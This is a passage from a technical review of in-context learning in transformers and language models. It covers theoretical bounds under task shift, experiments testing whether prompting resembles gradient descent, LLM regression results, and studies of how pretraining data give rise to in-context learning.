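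The result on unusual tasks assumes that the model has learned the Bayes predictor and that the true task has positive density in the training distribution. It therefore can't explain why Goddard's transformers succeeded on tasks outside their training cap, where the density is zero. A more general version allows zero density, but then the bound no longer goes to zero as the number of examples grows.

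The result on the number of tasks assumes a loss that grows no faster than the size of the error. This excludes squared error on unbounded outputs, although Azizian and Hasan report their experiments in squared error. They suggest that a long-tailed mixture of tasks in text might have similar effects on language models, but they tested only numerical problems.

### A limit on the damage

A bound from July 2026 applies to any kind of task distribution but is much less precise. Liu and colleagues write $\mathbb{P}$ and $\mathbb{Q}$ for the distributions of training and test tasks, and treat each task as a distribution of input-output pairs. The distance between two tasks is the smallest average distance that the pairs of one must move to become the pairs of the other. For example, suppose one task is $y=x$ and the other is $y=2x$, with $x$ uniform between −1 and 1. If every point moves straight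 up or down, the average move is 0.5, so the distance between the tasks is at most 0.5.

The same idea gives a distance between task distributions, written $\mathbb{W}_1$, by matching training tasks to test tasks as cheaply as possible. For any fixed model $f$ with expected loss $R(f)$,

$$\big|R_{\mathbb P}(f)-R_{\mathbb Q}(f)\big|\le C\,\mathbb W_1(\mathbb P,\mathbb Q)$$

The loss can therefore rise at most in proportion to the distance. The constant $C$ depends on how sharply the model and the loss respond to small changes in the prompt.

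The theorem assumes that inputs and outputs are bounded, which excludes the normal distributions used in most regression studies. It also assumes that the examples are independent given the task. For transformers, the proof that $C$ is finite leaves out position encodings, so the order of the examples can't matter, although it matters a great deal in text.

Even where the assumptions hold, the bound is probably too loose to be much use for predicting the error. In the proof for transformers, $C$ includes a product of one factor per layer. If each of 12 layers could double a small difference, the product would be 4,096. A version for prompts with $k$ examples adds several terms, including $k^{-1/(d_x+d_y)}$, where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the dimensions of the input and output. With $d_x = 20$ and $d_y = 1$, halving this term takes about two million times as many examples, whereas OLS needs only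 20 examples in total to solve the noiseless problem.

The distance is also the same in both directions, although training on a wide range of tasks and testing on a narrow one is usually much easier than the reverse. Liu and colleagues' experiments compared two training objectives and didn't test the transfer bound.

### A guarantee for tasks that training covers

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, reached a more optimistic result. They measured the shift by the chi-squared divergence, which compares how likely each task is at test and in training:

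$$\chi^2(\mathbb Q,\mathbb P)+1=\mathbb E_{\mathbb P}\left[\left(\frac{\text{test density}}{\text{training density}}\right)^2\right]$$

If the test uses only tasks that made up a share $p$ of training, in the same proportions as before, this equals $1/p$. They then bound the error beyond what noise makes unavoidable:

$$\text{excess error}\le 4R\sqrt{\big(\chi^2(\mathbb Q,\mathbb P)+1\big)\,\mathcal E}\;+\;2B$$

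Here $R$ limits the size of the functions, and $\mathcal E$ is how much worse the trained transformer does than the Bayes predictor on the training distribution. $B$ is the average squared difference between the Bayes predictor's output and the true function on the test tasks.

The size of the shift appears only next to $\mathcal E$, which a larger transformer and more training data can make as small as we like. Ma and colleagues also show that $B$ shrinks as the prompt gets longer. For functions of smoothness $\beta$ in $d$ dimensions, the excess error after $n$ examples is at most a constant times $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. This bound falls faster for smoother functions, and the transformer achieves it without being given $\beta$. No method could improve on the exponent, even with knowledge of the test distribution.

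The square root quantifies how little a model learns about rare tasks. For tasks that made up one in 10,000 training prompts, the square root multiplies the first term by 100, and $\mathcal E$ would have to be 10,000 times smaller to compensate.

If training can't produce some of the test tasks, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee. The divergence can be infinite even when training could produce them all. With normally distributed weights, this happens once the test weights are $\sqrt2$ times as large as in training, so Garg's tripled weight vectors would be far beyond the range that any such guarantee covers. The guarantee also doesn't cover new families of functions.

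Ma and colleagues assume bounded functions and a training process that finds the best possible weights. They don't calculate how large the transformer has to be. They acknowledge that finetuning may still help if the model is too small, the training data are too few, the shift is large or the test includes tasks that training couldn't produce. In their simulations, a 24-layer transformer received 30 examples of functions with five inputs, and its error was nearly the same with and without a shift.

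### What researchers would have to measure in a language model

To apply any of these four results to a language model, researchers would first have to estimate something about its training tasks:

| Result | What researchers would need to know |
|---|---|
| Alignment formula of Letey and colleagues | A vector for each task, and how these vectors vary in the training text and at test |
| Task-selection bound of Azizian and Hasan | How probable the test task is in the training text |
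| Transfer bound of Liu and colleagues | Samples of tasks from both distributions, and how sharply the model responds to changes in its prompt |
| Robustness bound of Ma and colleagues | The ratio of test to training probability for every task, and how far the model is from the Bayes predictor |

The distance in the transfer bound may be the easiest to estimate, because it requires only samples of tasks, not their probabilities. But researchers would still have to divide the text into tasks and decide how far apart two tasks are. For example, they would have to decide whether translation into French is closer to translation into German or to correcting French grammar. Different answers would give different distances, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between them.

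The task vectors that Yan and colleagues found inside models might serve as coordinates for the alignment formula. However, these vectors come from the trained model, not from its training text. If they predicted the model's errors, this might only mean that the model represents a task poorly when it performs the task poorly.

A more modest goal would be to predict which test tasks will give a language model larger errors, as the misalignment term did for the two-layer transformer. Researchers could add artificial tasks to the model's training text in known proportions, rank the test tasks by expected error, and then test the model and compare its errors with the ranking. They would still not know how many similar tasks the text already contained.

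## Do large language models behave as the synthetic studies predict?

Nobody can list the tasks in a language model's training text, but researchers can give a trained model examples in a prompt and compare its behavior with what the synthetic studies predict. If in-context learning (ICL) in language models works by gradient descent, prompting a model with examples should have much the same effect as training it on them. If these models have learned a regression method, they should be able to fit new functions to numbers in the prompt.

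### The order of the examples

Shen and colleagues found far fewer near-zero weights in LLaMA-7B than von Oswald's construction requires. But a change of internal coordinates can hide zeros, so their tests of the model's behavior are more informative.

One of these tests uses the order of the examples. Suppose that ICL is equivalent to some training algorithm, which turns the original weights $\Theta_0$ into $\Theta_A$ when the examples come in order $A$ and into $\Theta_B$ when they come in order $B$. Then reordering the examples must change both outputs by the same amount:

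$$M_{\Theta_0}(A,x)-M_{\Theta_0}(B,x)=M_{\Theta_A}(x)-M_{\Theta_B}(x)$$

Equivalence means that the first terms on the two sides are equal, and so are the second terms, which proves the equation. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before each step, so their order has no effect and the right side is zero, but the left side is nonzero for a language model.

To measure how much the order of examples matters, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from AGNews, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, in ten random orders. They calculated how much the probability of each possible next token varied between orders, then added up the results. The model was much more sensitive to order when it read the examples in its prompt than when it trained on them, including when the training used stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which can update the weights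 after each small batch. Qwen-7B and GPT-J gave similar results.

LLaMA's predictions depend on the order of the examples, so it can't be running full-batch gradient descent exactly. Nor can it be exactly running ordinary least squares (OLS), ridge regression or the Bayes predictor for independently drawn examples, since these also ignore order. A small transformer trained on regression would presumably be sensitive to order too if it had position encodings, even if it came very close to OLS.

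The argument also does not exclude gradient descent that takes a step after each example, because the result can depend on the order of the examples. Suppose the rule is $y=x_1+x_2$, the examples are $(1,0)\to 1$ and $(1,1)\to 2$, and each step adds half the current error, times the input, to the weights. Starting from zero, one pass in this order gives the weights (1.25, 0.75), and one pass in the reverse order gives (1, 1). A full-batch step, which averages the two updates, gives (0.75, 0.5) in either order.

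Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, make this reply to Shen and colleagues and point out that Dai and colleagues had already applied gradient descent one example at a time. Shen's comparison with sequential methods is inconclusive because it made 200 passes through the same eight examples and took measurements every 20 passes. In the small example above, both orders reach (1, 1) after enough passes. Shen and colleagues likewise found that order mattered less as training continued. A fairer comparison would use a single pass, as Dai did.

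### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples

Shen and colleagues also compared how LLaMA-7B answered when prompted with one to eight examples and when fine-tuned on the same examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of a single layer, where the synthetic studies suggested a small inner model might be located. On most of the four datasets, accuracy was higher with prompting and rose faster as examples were added.

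The ten most probable next tokens also overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. However, two versions of the model fine-tuned with different learning rates or for different lengths of time usually had little overlap with each other either, so low overlap is weak evidence against the theory.

The accuracy results are more useful. Fine-tuning improved greatly when Shen and colleagues used 512 examples, which were too many to fit in LLaMA's prompt:

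| Dataset | Fine-tuning on 8 examples | Fine-tuning on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CB (whether one text implies another) | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 0.36 | 0.65 |

They counted an answer as correct only if the right label was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. SST-2 and RTE have two labels, so a score of 0.36 suggests that the fine-tuned model often answered with something that wasn't a label. The CB result is also puzzling, because Deutch and colleagues list only 250 training examples for that dataset.

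Shen and colleagues report that fine-tuning needed many more examples to match what prompting achieved with a few. They suggest that a prompted model may simply recognize the task, but the comparison mainly counts against Dai's version of the theory, in which a prompt acts like fine-tuning of the language model itself. In von Oswald's version, gradient descent adjusts a much simpler model inside the transformer, which might take far fewer examples. Shen and colleagues tried to cover this possibility by fine-tuning single layers, but they acknowledge that they couldn't search every part of the network where such a model might be.

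In a newer comparison, *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3-8B on a less familiar task. The model had to classify pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 as "Baz" or "Rud", depending on which side of a straight line they fell. The researchers prompted and fine-tuned it on the same examples in the same order, with up to 200 examples per class. This time the two methods reached similar accuracy at similar speeds. That fits the idea that prompting had an advantage on news and film reviews because the model already knew those tasks, although the fine-tuning settings also differed between the studies.

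However, prompting and fine-tuning led to different mistakes. When prompted, the model tended to place the boundary too close to the diagonal, as if the question were which of the two numbers was larger. It also tended to repeat a label along rows and columns that contained a number from the examples. Fine-tuning produced a weaker bias toward the diagonal. Prompted Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 8 to 27 billion weights showed the same patterns as prompted Llama, and some were less accurate.

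Fine-tuning also pushed the internal activations into two clusters, one for each class, while prompting preserved much more information about the individual numbers. Confavreux and colleagues conclude that ICL in these models probably relies on expectations from pretraining rather than literal gradient descent.

Their most revealing result came from prompts in which the two labels strictly alternated. After enough examples, Llama gave every new query the next label in the alternation, whatever its numbers were, even if the same pair had appeared in the prompt with the other label. More complicated repeating patterns had little or no effect.

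This is absurd as classification but sensible for a model trained on text. In most regression studies, the experimenters draw the examples independently, so their order contains no information. The order of items in text often does, and a long run of perfectly alternating labels would be very unlikely if the order were random. The model therefore followed a pattern that was reasonable to expect given its training. Wang and colleagues found something similar in small transformers, which favored whichever function from their training best fitted the prompt.

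### Similarity scores for untrained models

Dai's main evidence for the gradient-descent account was that prompting and fine-tuning changed a model's attention outputs in somewhat similar directions. Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the smaller of Dai's two models and found a problem with how Dai had calculated the similarity score.

Dai and colleagues scaled each output vector to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples. Let $z$ be that original output, and suppose that prompting adds a random vector $r$ and fine-tuning adds an unrelated random vector $r'$. If the squared length of each is three times that of $z$, both new outputs are twice as long as $z$. After scaling, the first change is

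$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}=\frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}$$

and the second is the same with $r'$ in place of $r$. Both contain $-z$, so they point in partly the same direction even though $r$ and $r'$ have nothing in common. In a space with many dimensions, their cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert\cdot 2\lVert z\rVert}=\frac14$$

Dai had reported 0.19 for this model. Without the scaling, the average over six datasets fell to 0.10.

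Deutch and colleagues then calculated the scores for a model with random weights, which can't learn in context. They used the corrected measure for attention outputs, and a second measure for changes in how strongly the model attends to each token of the query text.

| Dataset | Outputs, trained model | Outputs, untrained model | Attention, trained model | Attention, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
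| SST-2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST-5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

On the first measure, the trained and untrained models both average about 0.09, so the trained model's score is not evidence that it learned to imitate gradient descent. The second measure is less damaging to Dai's account, because the trained model averages 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, though most of that gap comes from a single dataset.

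The structure of the model also gives reason to doubt that a prompt acts like ordinary fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer's weights also depends on later layers, because the error travels backward from the final output. Deutch and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent that trains each layer using only information available at that layer. It raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention. They caution that the increase may have an unrelated cause, such as their method's larger weight updates. Their measures are also based on the assumption that every layer performs gradient descent, so a model that did so in only a few layers could still get a low score.

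### Regression without the ICL objective

These results count against the explanation that language models learn in context by gradient descent, but a model could still fit functions very well by other means. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) tested how well 12 language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, fit functions without extra training. They wrote each problem as plain text, with numbered features and an output, gave 50 examples and asked for the next output.

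In one problem, the output depended on only one of three inputs. The average absolute errors over 100 runs included:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Claude 3 Opus came third of 31 methods. Its result is better than it looks, because the researchers had rounded the inputs to two decimal places. Rounding shifts an input by 0.0025 on average, and the weights averaged 50, so rounding alone would cause an error of about 0.125. Linear regression could hardly have done better. Claude also beat two methods that combine decision trees, but this is less impressive because decision trees have to approximate a straight line with steps. The problem was also much easier than Garg's, with 3 inputs instead of 20 and far more examples than necessary.

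The models also did well on several nonlinear functions. On Friedman #2, a standard test function with four inputs, only regression with polynomial terms beat Claude 3 Opus. On a line with added waves, a function Vacareanu and colleagues invented for the study, eight of the ten best methods were language models. That curve has one input and changes smoothly, so joining neighboring points with straight lines would probably work well too. Vacareanu and colleagues also tested 70 versions of a method that averages the nearest examples. Claude 3 Opus beat all of them on every dataset in that comparison, which ruled out such averaging as a simpler explanation for its results.

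The language models did poorly on functions generated by random neural networks, although they generally did better than simple rules such as predicting the average. Garg's small transformer could learn random two-layer networks in context, but it had been trained on millions of them.

Vacareanu and colleagues checked in several ways for contamination, meaning that the models had already seen the test problems in training. Claude 3 Opus had the best average rank on their five new functions, so its success didn't depend on well-known ones. They also told three models the name of the standard function being tested, which should help a model that remembers it. GPT-4's error on Friedman #2 was 39.1 with the name and 32.8 without it, while Claude 3 Opus's was 5.4 with the name and 6.4 without it. None of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. They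 also tested Falcon 40B, whose training data are public. It beat both tree methods on a linear problem with one input, but they don't report searching its training data for regression problems.

These checks make it unlikely that the models had memorized the answers. They don't rule out that the models saw regression problems in training, because web text contains plenty of numerical tables and worked examples. Vacareanu and colleagues acknowledge that some contamination is possible. Still, their results show that a model can learn to do regression in context without being trained on the ICL objective.

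These results don't show which method the models use, and asking the models doesn't help much. In one case, Claude 3 Opus wrote out a linear formula for Friedman #2 and gave the answer as 436.60, close to the correct output of 434.54. But the formula comes to 4,070.70, so the model must have found its answer in some other way.

### Recognizing a task and learning a new one

The examples in a prompt can help a model recognize which familiar task the user wants (task recognition) or work out a new rule (task learning). Shen and colleagues credit Pan and colleagues (2023) with separating the two.

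Suppose a prompt contains film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" at random. The pairs no longer contain a rule, so a model that still classifies new reviews correctly must have recognized the task from the reviews and the choice of labels. Min and colleagues (2022) ran experiments of this kind. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) summarize them in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, writing that language models could often classify correctly even after random changes to the labels in the prompt.

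Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) reach a similar conclusion by theoretical argument in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They assume that the pretraining data are a mixture of hidden tasks, and prove that a model can learn these tasks efficiently from examples, mostly by identifying the right one. However, the proof covers tasks already in the mixture, which a model only needs to identify.

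Recognition alone can't explain the regression results. In one problem, the output was the input times a constant of about 39.8. Claude 3 Opus may well have recognized that the relation was linear, but it could only have got the constant from the prompt. In the synthetic studies' terms, this is a new task from a known family, and solving it takes both recognition and learning.

Niu and colleagues built tasks from randomly chosen tokens to make memorization practically impossible. They tested Llama models and Pythia, a series of open models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Some tasks required only copying, while others required the model to infer a simple rule about position.

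| Task | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Give the token that earlier followed the same 10 tokens | 99.9% | 100% |
| The same, with 10 different random tokens inserted each time | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Copy the first of four words | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Copy the second | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Copy the third | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Copy the last | 90.1% | 99.1% |

The near-perfect copying shows that ICL isn't just recall of the training text. But choosing one of the four words at random would be right 25% of the time, so Pythia-12B had learned almost nothing about copying the second or third word. A general method for inferring rules from examples would easily learn such a simple rule. This is clearer evidence of limited task learning than Llama's failure on Wang and colleagues' word-classification task, because that task was hard as well as new.

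Niu and colleagues also found that Pythia models copied common tokens more reliably than rare ones. They estimated how common a token was from its number in the model's vocabulary, since the method that builds the vocabulary usually adds common tokens first. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the correlation between this number and accuracy was −0.76. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens shrank early in training, then stayed roughly constant, and was similar across model sizes.

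They conclude that ICL is more than memorization but falls short of a symbolic algorithm, which would copy any token equally well. The effect of rare tokens doesn't quite prove that ICL falls short. A model that has hardly ever seen a token may represent it poorly, so even a perfectly general copying procedure could fail to distinguish it from others. Poor representation is a less likely explanation for the failure to copy the second word, because those tests used common words.

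Niu and colleagues also argue that more training or larger models wouldn't remove these limits. The Llama results cast doubt on this for some tasks. Llama-3.1-8B is smaller than Pythia-12B but performed far better with the inserted tokens, though it was still poor at copying the second and third words.

### Learning from up to a hundred examples

A handful of examples may be too few for a fair test of learning. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 with up to 100 examples and collected 1.89 million predictions from each model. Eight of the nine tasks had yes-or-no answers, such as whether a string of digits contains an even number of zeros or whether a series of moves solves a maze. On most tasks, the models did best with 50 to 100 examples.

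De Wynter also trained conventional methods, such as decision trees and small neural networks, on five of the tasks. Because 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score 95%.

| Task | Language models, best average | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Check whether one string reverses another | 61% | 72% |
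| Check a series of stack operations | 73% | 72% |
| Check a vending machine's balance | 81% | 84% |

The comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage, since the conventional methods were trained on 2,000 examples. The differences between tasks are more interesting. Finding a pattern and checking a reversal look about equally easy to a person, but the average scores were 94% for the first and 61% for the second. When the models had to calculate the vending machine's balance themselves, they were right only 16% of the time, and more examples barely helped.

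De Wynter counts a task as learned only if the error stays low whatever distribution the test inputs come from. This is stricter than the usual definition in learning theory, which assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Accuracy fell as the queries became less like the examples, and it fell most when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that ICL is a form of learning but not a robust one. That may be too harsh, because the average decline was small. The study also tested a shift between the examples in the prompt and the query, so it doesn't show what happens when a task differs from those in pretraining.

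On one maze task, accuracy rose with more examples partly because the models learned to answer in the required format. They scored 9% with two examples and no instructions, and 77% with 100 examples. Random yes-or-no answers would have scored about 50%, so with two examples the models were mostly failing to use the required format, which de Wynter counted as an error.

Two variations show that the models could work out the task from more than one source. In the first, de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words. Accuracy started very low, but with enough examples it came close to the accuracy with real instructions, so the models must have inferred much of the task from the examples. In the second, all the examples given to GPT-4o had the answer "no", yet it did at least as well on average as with ordinary examples. A learner that relied only on those examples would have no reason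 to answer "yes", so GPT-4o must have used the instructions and what it already knew.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because experimenters can't control that step. De Wynter expects them to do better on these tasks but still struggle with complex ones and unfamiliar inputs.

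## How does in-context learning arise when no one trains for it?

Language models trained on ordinary text learn from examples in a prompt, though unevenly. To find out where this in-context learning (ICL) comes from, researchers must also train models without an ICL objective. Some build artificial training data that differ from the test prompts. Others start with natural text, change part of it or part of the training loss, and measure the effect on ICL.

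### Documents with hidden topics

Xie and colleagues start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject. A short biography might give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model that recognizes it as a biography can predict the next words better. A prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then stops after Marie Curie's name, is an odd document because it jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. But each example fits the biography pattern, so the model can continue with "Polish".

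To test this, they generated 1,000 artificial documents totaling about 10 million tokens, each following one of five hidden concepts. A concept is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes from token to token with fixed probabilities and determines which token appears. Each test prompt joined short, independent examples from one concept with separators, so the prompts were very unlikely to occur as documents.

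Their theory explains when a model can cope with such prompts. Let $\theta^*$ be the concept behind the prompt and $\theta$ a rival. After $n$ examples, an ideal model multiplies the odds in favor of the rival by $e^{n r_n(\theta)}$, where

$$r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}$$

The rival drops out if $r_n$ settles at a negative value. This happens when the evidence within each example outweighs the confusion from the unnatural joins:

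$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)>\varepsilon_{\text{start}}+\varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $k$ is the length of an example, $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average evidence against the rival from its $j$-th token, and the two $\varepsilon$ terms bound the evidence lost at the joins. Suppose each token provides 0.5 units of evidence and the joins can remove up to 3 units per example. Examples of 5 tokens provide only 2.5 units, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Examples of 10 tokens provide 5 units, which leaves at least 2 after the joins, and five such examples shift the odds by a factor of about $e^{10}$, or 22,000.

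A 16-layer transformer given 64 examples of 10 tokens each was right 85% of the time. A 4-layer transformer's accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points when the same four examples were reordered, and Shen and colleagues measured a similar sensitivity to order in LLaMA. In-context learning failed when Xie and colleagues trained on a single concept or on random transitions between tokens.

The model had seen the tasks in training, though not in the prompt format. The theorem requires the prompt's concept to be one of the training concepts, and ICL failed when the researchers tested five new ones. This failure is unsurprising because the model trained on only five concepts, whereas the transformers in Raventós and colleagues' study needed to train on thousands of tasks before they could handle new ones.

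Wies and colleagues removed several of the restrictions, including hidden Markov models, perfect pretraining and an unlimited number of examples. However, they assume that every hidden task has a minimum probability in pretraining. If that minimum is one in 1,000, the text can contain at most 1,000 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the variety of real text.

### Bursts of rare items

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) examined which properties of the data make a model use its context when it could rely on memory instead. The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence contained eight images with their labels, followed by a query image. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize the labels.

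Some sequences were "bursty", meaning that the query's character also appeared three times among the eight examples. A second character appeared three times as well, so that the most common label wasn't always correct. In text, a rare name similarly tends to appear several times in one article and then not at all in the next thousand.

The researchers tested ICL by randomly assigning the labels 0 and 1 to two characters the model had never seen and showing it four labeled examples of each. They tested memory separately by using familiar characters and leaving the query's character out of the examples.

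A higher share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened memory. Giving each character several possible labels had the same effect, as did raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. In some runs, the model first learned from context and later shifted toward memory.

In these experiments every character was equally common, and no model did well on both tests. Chan and colleagues then made the frequency of the $x$-th most common character proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0$ the models used only context, and with a large $\alpha$ they used mainly memory. At $\alpha=1$ they did well on both tests. At this value, the ten most common of the 12,800 characters (including rotated and mirrored versions) account for about 29% of appearances, enough to be worth memorizing, while thousands of others remain very rare. Word frequencies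 in natural languages also follow this pattern with $\alpha$ close to 1, although Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the training setup.

They argue that these results count against the view that language models only draw on examples seen in training. The test characters were new, but the model only had to find a similar image in the prompt and copy its label. Every training sequence already had the form of eight labeled examples and a query, and in bursty sequences copying the matching label gives the right answer. Unlike Xie's experiment, which keeps the tasks and changes the format, this one keeps the format and removes the need to learn from context.

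The two studies also got different results for recurrent networks, an older design that reads one item at a time. Chan's never did better than chance at ICL. In Xie's experiment, one reached 96% accuracy and beat every transformer. Which architecture can learn in context evidently depends on the training data.

### Learning from word pairs

*From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* (Wibisono and Wang, 2024) studies training data that is further from the prompt format. Its training sentences contain related words, such as a country and its capital, scattered among unrelated ones. The paper proves that a continuous bag of words model trained on such sentences can complete a prompt of country–capital pairs, even though the model ignores word order and predicts each word from an average over all the others in the sentence.

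In the simplest case, every sentence has $S$ words, including exactly one of $K$ country–capital pairs. When the number of unrelated words is very large, the model correctly completes a prompt with $\ell$ example pairs if and only if

$$2\ell+1<\frac{K(S-1)^2}{(S-2)^2}$$

With 10 pairs and 8-word sentences, the right side is 13.6, so the model succeeds with up to six examples and fails with seven. More examples make it fail because it gets its answer from the association between the queried country and its capital, and the examples only interfere. This is strange behavior for a learner, so the term in-context *learning* seems too strong here.

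The examples in the prompt matter when a country is also paired with something other than its capital, such as its currency. If each training sentence contains either two country–capital pairs or two country–currency pairs, capitals tend to appear with other capitals. A prompt full of capitals then makes another capital more likely than a currency. This is task recognition, and it requires neither attention nor word order.

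Wibisono and Wang's results with LLaMA 2 fit this account. Given six countries with their capitals, the model correctly named a seventh country's capital 96% of the time when the capital was the country's largest city, and 58% of the time when it wasn't. Large cities presumably appear more often in text. But the researchers stress that their theorems don't show that transformers learn this way.

Their own transformer depended much more on format. They trained it on a synthetic corpus in which a country's capital could appear anywhere in the sentence, while its three-letter Olympic code always came directly after the country's name, as it would in a prompt. With five examples, the transformer was right 99% of the time on codes and 7% on capitals. The model that ignores word order scored 79% on codes and 65% on capitals.

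They also describe two tasks on which ICL fails completely:

| Training sequences | Test prompt | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of three in which the third token repeats the first: a b a, c d c, e f e | a b b, c d d, e f | f | e |
| A related pair at the two ends of a sentence, with other words between | Several pairs side by side, then the first half of another pair | Its partner | An unrelated word, or the partner of the prompt's first word |

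Wibisono and Wang state both failures as theorems about a model with the lowest possible training loss. Having the lowest loss can't guarantee these failures by itself, because a flexible model could give any answer to prompts that never occur in training without changing its loss. The better evidence comes from their experiments, where transformers with one and five layers were right at most 1% of the time on either task.

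Another experiment in the same paper makes the first failure look less fundamental. When the training data included some blocks that repeated the first token and some that repeated the second, a five-layer transformer learned to tell from the prompt which kind to continue, with about 97% accuracy. When the training data contains only one pattern, learning to distinguish patterns doesn't improve a model's predictions during training.

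### Parallel phrases in real text

All of these training sets are artificial. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) tests whether real text contains something like example pairs. It defines a parallel structure as a pair of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow the same template. For example, an article might mention "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "infant mortality in 2013".

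To find such pairs automatically, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on the earlier phrase for one step and checked whether it became better at predicting the end of the later phrase. If $c$ and $x$ are the beginning and last token of the later phrase, the strength of the pair is

$$\log p(x\mid c;\,w_{\text{after}})-\log p(x\mid c;\,w_{\text{before}})$$

where $w_{\text{before}}$ and $w_{\text{after}}$ are the model's weights before and after that step. In practice they trained on batches of 128 earlier phrases at once to save computation. The strongest pairs were on average 343 tokens apart and ranged from exact repetitions to a basketball player's name followed by the player's position.

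They then replaced the last token of the later phrase in each of these pairs with a random token and continued training GPT-2 models on the damaged text. As a control, they replaced the same number of tokens chosen at random. The table gives average accuracy on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense, in percentage points above random guessing:

| Model size (weights) | Undamaged text | Random tokens replaced | Parallel structures damaged |
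|---|---|---|---|
| 345 million | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| 744 million | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 |
| 1.6 billion | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 |

Across the four model sizes tested, damaging the parallel structures reduced accuracy by 51% on average, compared with 1.5% for random damage. Damage that spared exact repetitions still reduced accuracy by 38%. With fine-tuning, the damaged models could learn the same tasks as well as the control models did, so they had mainly lost the ability to pick up a task from the prompt.

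This is the best direct evidence that ordinary text contains practice for ICL, but it has two weaknesses. The relative loss was smaller in the two larger models (37% and 38%) than in the 345-million-parameter one (52%), and modern models are hundreds of times larger. More seriously, the random tokens not only remove the practice but also teach the model that a pattern from earlier in the text will not continue. The researchers chose this method because training from scratch was too expensive and they wanted finished models to unlearn the ability. The result shows that training on damaged parallel structures can weaken ICL, but it doesn't quite show that intact ones created it.

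### Training without the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models from scratch, without altering the text, to test the popular idea that induction heads underlie ICL in general. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Olsson and colleagues (2022) had suggested the idea because language models form induction heads rather suddenly early in training, at about the same time as ICL improves.

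The HAPAX training method is named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the same context window. The repeated pair stays in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict the token that completes it. This removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. The experiment compared a HAPAX model with an ordinary one, both with a billion weights.

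At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at copying repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. In a control run, ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect. When that run ended, after 5,000 of the 19,900 training steps, accuracy was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 93.5% for the control and 13.3% for HAPAX.

The researchers then gave both final models 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the five examples by chance. A second version of the test excluded examples that contained the right answer.

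| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer never in examples | HAPAX, answer never in examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
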